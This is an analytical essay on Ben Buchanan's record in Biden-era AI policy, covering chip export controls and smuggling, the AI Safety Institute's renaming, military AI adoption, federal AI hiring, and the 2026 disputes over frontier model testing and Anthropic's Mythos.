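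Nvidia objected to the China controls too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argued that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Sacks argued in 2025 that the United States should spread its technology widely before Huawei took the market. He also thought smuggling was easy to catch, because the chips travel in server racks weighing about two tons and an inspector can count them at a data center.

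At a Johns Hopkins symposium in April 2025, Buchanan answered the complaint about lost sales. Nvidia's stock had done very well before Trump's tariffs, he said, and "they've done just fine, because there's extraordinary demand for AI chips". Combs (2025), in *'Nvidia has done just fine'*, also reports him saying that the Chinese chip industry had not caught up in quality or processing power. Allen had explained in January that the controls might cost Nvidia little for the time being because the company was selling every chip its manufacturer could make, so any chip it could not sell in one country went to a customer elsewhere.

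This answers the concern about short-term revenue well, but only for the China controls. Companies did not have to comply with the diffusion rule until May 2025, so Nvidia's success up to April couldn't show that the rule was harmless. It also doesn't address Huang's longer-term worry. A company can sell all its chips this year and still lose a market for good if customers there rewrite their software for a competitor's chips.

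Buchanan's 2020 article contains a better reply than his symposium answer to the charge that the controls made China build its own chip supply. China created a national chip fund in 2014 and, long before the Biden controls, aimed to meet 80% of its chip demand domestically by 2030. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers, but Beijing already wanted them to. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again in the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it.

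### What Buchanan would change

In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan says he would have used the 2023 performance-density measure from the start. That measure would have kept the H800 out of China, and omitting it was a mistake that gave Chinese developers a year to buy chips close to the best available. He also regrets waiting until December 2024 to restrict high-bandwidth memory.

His concession on equipment is more serious. The administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments over their companies' sales of chipmaking machines to China. It could instead have banned nearly all of those sales under the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Buchanan calls this the "more aggressive option" and says he personally always favored going further.

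His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said that exports of chipmaking equipment to China roughly doubled after the controls began. Schneider also described how the government might restrict one Chinese factory and leave another across the street free to buy. Figures from the trade association SEMI also show equipment sales in China rising by roughly 75%, from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024. Much of that equipment was for older kinds of chips, which the controls allowed, and some companies were stockpiling before further limits. Still, the administration left some of its largest gaps in the controls on equipment, where Buchanan had said in 2020 that controls would work best. He nevertheless says he "wouldn't second-guess much of it".

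Buchanan himself raised what he called the best counterargument he never heard, that the rules are hard to enforce because Commerce's export-control bureau is "chronically underfunded" and Chinese buyers can hide behind subsidiaries. "I don't buy that argument," he says, because the government "should do this and could do this". But his answer describes what a better-funded agency could achieve. He admits he would have strengthened enforcement if he had had a freer hand, so the administration was writing rules faster than it was building the capacity to enforce them.

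### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, nearly three times the diffusion rule's ordinary limit for a country. The range is too wide to establish how much smuggling took place, but judging by the middle estimate, the controls seem to have made chips more expensive and harder to get without stopping the trade.

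Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting Nvidia chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Sacks's inspector would not detect this, because all the chips would still be there. The diffusion rule would have closed part of this gap, because companies using the exemption for the 18 partners had to promise not to rent customers from outside the group enough computing power to train an advanced model. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* warned in June 2025 that formally repealing the rule would leave no American export control on such cloud services.

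Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed several times. His administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December announced that it would permit sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put the H200 decision into a rule in January. Applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed could now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20. Buchanan had told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that "the policy stuck" and that lobbying had failed to overcome a growing bipartisan consensus, but this soon looked too optimistic.

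In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. Data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China now need a license for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, though American-owned companies are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that the rule followed an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia.

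All five of those countries had faced limits under the diffusion rule, which also favored American cloud companies. The new rule has no worldwide quotas and doesn't restrict Poland or Switzerland, so it avoids much of what had offended allies. But eighteen months after calling the Biden rule "ill-conceived", Commerce had returned to one of that rule's central ideas, that controlling chips bound for China also requires controlling chips in other countries.

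Some of the best evidence for Buchanan's basic argument comes from Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. If he was right, compute limited what even a strong Chinese laboratory could do, and the controls would have had more effect if Chinese companies had been unable to rent the banned chips.

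The gap between the two countries' models is harder to interpret. Sacks put China three to six months behind in June 2025. A year later, after leaving the White House, he put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). These are rough guesses by one critic of the Biden policy, but they give no sign that China was catching up. It is also impossible to tell from them how much of the lead came from the controls rather than from American companies' greater spending, or how large the lead would be if China had been free to buy every chip it wanted. Buchanan can fairly say that the policy delayed China somewhat, but the figures suggest a lead of months, which is a modest result for controls that had been in place for almost four years.

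America's lead in the best models has not stopped Chinese companies from winning American customers. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, because it was good, fast and cheap. No export rule keeps American companies from buying American chips or models, so this is not the loss of markets that Nvidia and Microsoft predicted. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that building the best models and spreading AI through the world's markets are separate competitions, and that compute mainly helps with the first.

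## What does Buchanan say was achieved, and how much of it lasted?

Apart from chip policy, Buchanan claims partial credit for a federal testing body, a directive on military and intelligence use of AI, a hacking contest and extensive hiring. The testing body has lasted best, under a new name, while most of the new staff were gone within months. His list is narrower than the administration's own. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) also included work on identifying AI-generated content and combating AI-generated sexual images, but Buchanan told ChinaTalk that "we focused on the national security risks".

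### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, tested models that companies chose to submit. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) credit the institute with developing standardized tests. They also say it worked with the Energy Department and Anthropic to check whether models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons.

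The institute nearly lost much of its staff. In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, and Lawfare cited an Axios report that this might "gut" the institute. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Commerce told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also gave the center new tasks, including comparing American models with foreign ones and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

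The center's main activity, testing unreleased models, continued. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) traces this testing back to the Biden administration. NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, though it later took the announcement down, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed under Biden, so the program had grown from two leading developers to five. The program probably survived because it was voluntary and the companies found it useful.

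### The memorandum and military adoption

The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the newest models faster, and an accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The memorandum also directed the AI Safety Institute to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

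Buchanan doesn't claim that the memorandum changed much in practice. He told ChinaTalk that it gave officials "a lot of top cover and direction" but that "we were all out by January". He also said that for almost all his time in the White House, staff couldn't use modern AI tools on government computers, even unclassified ones. He now judges adoption by how soon agencies can use a model in classified work after its release, and by how far they redesign the work around it. As a warning, he cites the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used to defeat France in the Second.

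In late 2025 Buchanan and Collins wrote that Trump had not repealed the memorandum but had made little progress on it and had pushed out experts needed to carry it out. Buchanan cites Vinh Nguyen, chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, whose firing he blames on the activist Laura Loomer.

Adoption has since sped up. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to prepare to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which is close to what Buchanan wanted.

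Hegseth's strategy also called for contracts that allow any lawful use of a model. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. The political scientist Yascha Mounk discusses the dispute in an interview, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Buchanan and Collins had called strict guardrails "essential to earning the trust" of developers. The break with Anthropic gives their claim some support, although Anthropic's competitors kept working with the department and Buchanan advises Anthropic.

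### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2016 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which computers tried to hack one another without human help. They could do it, but not nearly as well as the best human hackers. Buchanan says he was "a big advocate" in 2023 of trying again with newer AI.

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge that August. Organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and each team built a system to find and patch them automatically. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Several teams released their systems for anyone to use.

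The contest continued under Trump without much change. Its effect is harder to judge because companies were working on the same problem. Google's Big Sleep system, which Buchanan also mentions, was finding serious flaws in real software outside the contest. Buchanan claims only that the challenge "told us a lot". That seems fair, because the contest gave officials a public measure of AI's bug-finding ability before AI hacking became an urgent concern in 2026.

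### More than a thousand hires?

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration hired "probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024" to build up the government's knowledge of AI. The published counts are much lower:

- **March 2024:** at least 172, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), which counted from the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110
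- **July 2024:** more than 200, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024)
- **November 2024:** more than 250, according to OPM (2024), the government's personnel office

Even these figures used a generous definition. The task force counted "AI-enabling" roles, which included product managers, privacy lawyers and technical recruiters.

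Buchanan's number could still be right. The official counts omit the first ten months of 2023, and the task force's hiring plans excluded the Defense Department, which expected to hire more than 2,500 people by the end of fiscal year 2024. If the department hired 750 of them, the total would reach a thousand. But there seems to be no public figure for how many it hired. In the essay with Collins, published around the time of the interview, Buchanan wrote only of "hundreds".

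Applications to the government's technology programs nearly quadrupled in the month after the order. Buchanan said in Axios' *AI executive order hits 6 month mark* (2024) that agencies had "been flooded with applications" from people who knew they would earn less in government.

Most of the recruits did not stay long. Bennett (2025) reports in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency fired hundreds of recent technology hires. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 AI experts, estimated that 10% of them, or about 25 people, were still in government by April 2025. This is only her estimate, and she had resigned unhappily 23 days into the new administration, but other former officials also told Bennett that most were gone.

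The Biden administration's hiring methods made these employees easier to dismiss. To move quickly, agencies used temporary appointments and one- or two-year fellowships, and even permanent recruits usually began with a probation period. Musk's team targeted employees on probation or fixed terms.

The Trump administration soon tried to recruit similar people. In April 2025 its budget office told agencies to hire staff with experience building AI systems. The administration later created the U.S. Tech Force, a recruitment program described in Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, with an initial target of about 1,000 technologists.

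### What Buchanan considers unfinished

In their essay, Buchanan and Collins argue that private companies can't keep America's lead in AI on their own. They want the government to help with electricity, visas and protection from spies. In return, companies would help agencies understand AI and use it for national security.

Electricity gets the most attention. Buchanan and Collins cite an Anthropic estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They say China has installed more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in a single month, "almost double" what American AI companies will need. This comparison is misleading, because most of the capacity added in such months was solar, and Chinese solar panels produce only about 15% of their maximum output on average:

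- average output of 90 gigawatts of solar: 90 × 0.15 ≈ 14 gigawatts
- share of the 50 gigawatts needed: 14 ÷ 50 ≈ 28%

Data centers run day and night, so one record month of Chinese construction would cover about a quarter of the American need. But China is building much faster than the United States, and Buchanan and Collins are right that it already produces more than twice as much electricity.

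They blame Trump for cutting support for clean energy and transmission lines. But Biden didn't sign an order to speed up power and data centers for AI until January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, and Trump revoked it that July. Buchanan considers the policy essential to the American lead, yet it came too late for the administration to carry it out.

On talent, the essay cites a Georgetown study which found that 70% of top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. It criticizes Trump's $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which many skilled workers use, and warns that international enrollment at universities might fall by 30 to 40% in 2025. Enrollment did fall that autumn, but by less than the essay warned. The Institute of International Education later found that new international enrollment fell by 17% and the total by 1%.

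Their security proposals include warning companies about foreign hacking attempts and helping them vet foreign recruits. They mainly want to protect model weights, since a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. Companies that work with the government on national security would have to meet standards like those for defense contractors.

It's less clear what would make both sides keep the bargain. Companies want electricity and visas now, but the help they would give agencies in return is vague and hard to enforce. Buchanan and Collins admit that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy".

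Buchanan and Collins (2026) return to the problem of adoption in *The Bitter Struggle*, a book Penguin Random House scheduled for November 10, 2026. According to the publisher's summary, they argue that democracies are failing to deploy AI and that the hardest conflicts will be internal, such as those between security and liberty and between speed and caution.

### Was there a plan for transformative AI?

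According to *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Understanding AI's response to Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein, Buchanan expects transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) before the end of the decade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The article's complaint is that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but it is unclear what that would involve.

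The Biden program is open to the objection that test reports, a few hundred hires and a delay for China are a small response if machines may soon do much of the work that people are paid for. On jobs, Executive Order 14110 mostly called for studies and guidance. Buchanan and Collins don't go much further in their essay. They write that the government may have to retrain workers or "facilitate a restructured economy", but they don't explain how. Andreessen made almost the opposite criticism, because he thought the White House planned to take control of the industry.

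When ChinaTalk asked Buchanan how AI would change the intelligence agencies themselves, he said that officials had made only "the very beginnings of gestures of an answer", because "the tech wasn't there" in 2023 and 2024. In the essay, he and Collins argue that the government first has to understand the technology well enough to make hard choices about it.

This is partly reasonable, since a detailed plan written in 2023 for machines that nobody had built would probably have been wrong. But Buchanan also says he foresaw the importance of computing power by 2020 and that events have proved him right, and his publisher calls AI progress "so predictable". If progress was that predictable, the administration had time to prepare at least some options for unemployment or a sudden jump in capabilities. The expert staff he wanted to build up first was also the easiest part of the program for Trump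 to undo.

### The article with Dean Ball

By 2026 Buchanan was asking for more than the Biden administration had required. On May 4 he published a *New York Times* article with Dean Ball, the main staff author of Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The article's opening appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). The two agreed that AI posed "immediate risks to national security", that the country was competing with authoritarian powers to control the technology, and that "Washington lacks urgency".

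Ball and Buchanan asked for tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits for frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026). Independent experts, overseen by the government, would check developers' safety claims and methods. Executive Order 14110 had relied on companies' own test reports, with no outside check. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay six months earlier, Buchanan had still wanted CAISI to work with companies voluntarily.

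Critics on the right mostly attacked Ball. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* reports that his former allies among the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, denounced him as a turncoat. Ball has said he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", and in a long defense he called the state "a kind of tragic necessity". The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* described the audit proposal as regulatory capture for Anthropic's benefit. Sacks had made a similar accusation against the company the year before.

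Buchanan's advisory work for Anthropic makes that suspicion understandable. Whether audits would protect large companies depends mainly on who pays for them. If the rule covered only frontier models, most startups would be exempt, but a small company trying to build one would feel the cost more than Anthropic would. The right was also more divided than the attacks on Ball suggest. The American Conservative argued that conservatives should reject both "uncritical acceleration and reactionary panic".

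### Frontier model testing in 2026

The Trump administration was already considering its own system for checking models when the article appeared. One reason was Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about its effect on the financial sector, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took his concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

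Early drafts of an executive order would have invited companies to give the government access to their models 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the signing, saying he did not want to weaken the American lead. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The order he signed on June 2 shortened the period to 30 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

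Under the new order, officials develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and use them to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The order is closer to Biden's voluntary testing agreements than to the reporting duty that Trump revoked:

| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
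|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Which models | Mainly those above a compute threshold | Those with advanced hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | During planning and training, and afterward | Up to 30 days before release |
| Main risks | Hacking, weapons, loss of human control | Hacking |
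| License needed for release | No | No |

Access to a model is more useful than a company's report on it, because officials can run their own tests. But they can't measure a model's abilities until it exists, whereas the old order required companies to report large training runs in advance. The new system is also voluntary. Buchanan still defends mandatory reporting as a small burden, and told ChinaTalk that one chief executive had estimated the work at about one employee-day a year. The Commerce Department's estimate was 330 hours, about 40 times as much.

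The Washington Times (2026) reported that the June order stated that it should not be read as a licensing requirement. But later that month, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down Mythos and its new public model, Fable 5. Axios wrote that this effectively created a licensing regime that might later affect other companies. Executive Order 14110 had not given officials that power.

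The government said national security required the cutoff. Anthropic replied that the technique wasn't dangerous, that competing models could do the same and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The Examiner complained that there was "no neutral way to settle it". Independent audits of the kind Ball and Buchanan wanted might have helped, but only if the auditors could see the government's evidence as well as the company's.

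Lost expertise also affected the new system. The order made the Treasury Department the lead agency for sharing information about software flaws. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that AI and cybersecurity were not among Treasury's core strengths, and blamed earlier cuts to cybersecurity agencies.

In September 2026 Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) doubted that this would change much and noted that the administration usually argued that AI companies could police themselves. That argument is hard to reconcile with the administration's decision in June to force one company to withdraw a model.
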